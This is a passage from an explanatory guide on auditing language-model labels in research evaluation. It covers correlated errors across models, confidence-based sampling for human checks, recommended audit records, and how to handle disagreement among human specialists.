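Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest for any pair was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike.

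Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. The comparison somewhat favours people, because other people's answers determined which answers counted as correct.

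Sentence pairs are much simpler than research papers, so an auditor should measure φ on the hand-labelled sample instead of using Kohli's figure. Preiss and Yang similarly screened their model settings for shared errors before analysing the reviews.

Even a judge with a different design may not give independent answers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a system that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other answers, and compared them with verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies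 gave the same wrong answer in 94.8% of verdicts.

Many of these "errors" are debatable. Among items rated by several people, Jev made 72 confident errors, and the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of those items. The models may share an interpretation of the criteria that some raters also held. Whether or not they do, agreement between models is poor evidence that specialists would agree with them.

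### Confidence as a guide to what people should check

Specialists could save time by checking only the labels a model is least confident about. Results from Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this would help a little. The two researchers measured how often a right verdict had a higher confidence score than a wrong one; chance would give 50%. Jev scored between 57% and 70% on six of the seven sets but 49% on essays by language learners. Perplexity's Decider, a second system of the same kind, scored between 60% and 78% on the same six and 52% on the essays.

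The confident labels still contained errors, and these were the errors other models were most likely to repeat. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. The main benefit was lower cost. Human specialists might correct more errors, but the study didn't test them as the second judge.

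The confidence that a language model states in words may also be a poor guide to which labels people should check. When Baumann and colleagues had people label the texts on which a model stated the least confidence, the results differed little from those with a random sample. In the tests based on the CRED codebook, models' confidence was too poorly calibrated to be used to decide which flags could skip human review.

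Checking only uncertain labels also makes the correction invalid, because confident labels then have no chance of being checked. An auditor can instead check, say, 1 in 10 of the uncertain papers and 1 in 100 of the confident ones, then count each error found in the first group as 10 errors and each error found in the second as 100. If confidence is uninformative, the estimate will be less precise but still valid.

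### What an audit should record

Guidance on using AI in evidence reviews has become stricter about disclosure. Cochrane and three other organisations that publish or support such reviews issued the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). It holds the people who write a review responsible for it, including their decision to use AI. They should also fully report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, according to a summary on the University of British Columbia's wiki. The statement supports the RAISE recommendations, which more than 30 people from organisations around the world helped to write, according to slides from the National Academies.

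*Large language models and responsible research evaluation* (Thelwall, 2026) compares the use of language models in research assessment with the Leiden Manifesto, ten principles from 2015 for using citation statistics responsibly. Thelwall finds that all ten still apply, including the principle that numbers should support expert judgement. Transparency is harder to achieve because nobody can fully understand how a model reaches a decision, though Thelwall says this is largely true of human experts too.

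An audit can be open to challenge without solving that problem. Its authors would need to publish at least the following:

| Record | What a critic can do with it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the label, with borderline examples | Tell whether a dispute is about the paper or the definition |
| Final prompt and all others tried | See whether the result depends on the wording |
| Model version, settings, date and raw output | Check the labels after the company has changed or withdrawn the model |
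| Passage behind each flag | Read it in context and decide whether the fault is real |
| How the sample was drawn, and each paper's chance of selection | Recalculate the corrected share and its margin |
| Each specialist's label before any discussion | See where the specialists disagreed and try other ways of settling it |

The model version matters because two successive versions of Claude Sonnet barely agreed about which peer reviews showed real analysis. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the hypotheses, prompts and rules for choosing a model before the analysis, so that nobody can pick the combination that gives the best result.

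Thelwall proposes two additions to the manifesto. Evaluators should weigh costs against benefits, since a fully responsible method may be too expensive for a minor evaluation. They must also follow copyright law, which doesn't always allow them to process a paper with a model even if they can read it. An auditor may therefore be unable to share the full texts, but can usually identify the papers and quote short passages.

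Thelwall also advises testing scores for likely biases. For example, ChatGPT gives higher average scores to some fields and to articles with longer abstracts, though these differences may reflect quality. The hand-labelled sample can help if it is large enough to compare the model's errors between groups.

Correcting a total does not help an author whose paper has the wrong label. If a label could affect somebody's funding or reputation, a specialist should check that paper, whatever the audit's overall error rate.

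### When the human labels are disputed

The corrected estimate reflects how the specialists would have labelled every paper, and they may be wrong or disagree. Suppose two specialists label each of the 500 papers. They agree that 35 are positive, disagree about 20, and agree that the rest are negative. A third specialist labels 10 of the disputed papers positive, which gives the 45 cases in the example. The corrected share would be 7% if none of the disputed papers counted as positive and 11% if all of them did.

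A sample four times as large would halve the margin of error, but it wouldn't narrow this range if the specialists kept disagreeing at the same rate. The auditor should report both the margin of error and the range. If the disagreement comes from a vague definition, a clearer one may reduce it, but if the specialists have different ideas of what makes research important, the auditor may not be able to honestly report anything more precise than the range.

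People can also skew human labels towards a conclusion by choosing sympathetic specialists or rewriting their instructions. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it costs too much to be practical on a large scale. Trying another prompt takes minutes, while hiring and instructing another group of specialists may take weeks, and more people would know about it.

The specialists should give their labels before they see the model's, because suggested labels influence people. If seeing the model's answers led them to accept 10 of its 25 false positives, the corrected share in the example would be 11% instead of 9%.

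This rule is harder to follow when the question is whether a paper contains an error, because people working alone miss many errors. In the medical study led by Ruslan Rust, human reviewers found only about 27% of the known errors. If specialists miss most of the errors in the sample, they will wrongly count some of the model's correct flags as false positives, and the corrected share will be too low. They could first read each paper without help, then check the model's flags and record which errors they accepted only at that stage. Errors that both the specialists and the model missed would still not be counted, so the auditors should describe their result as a share of papers with confirmed errors.
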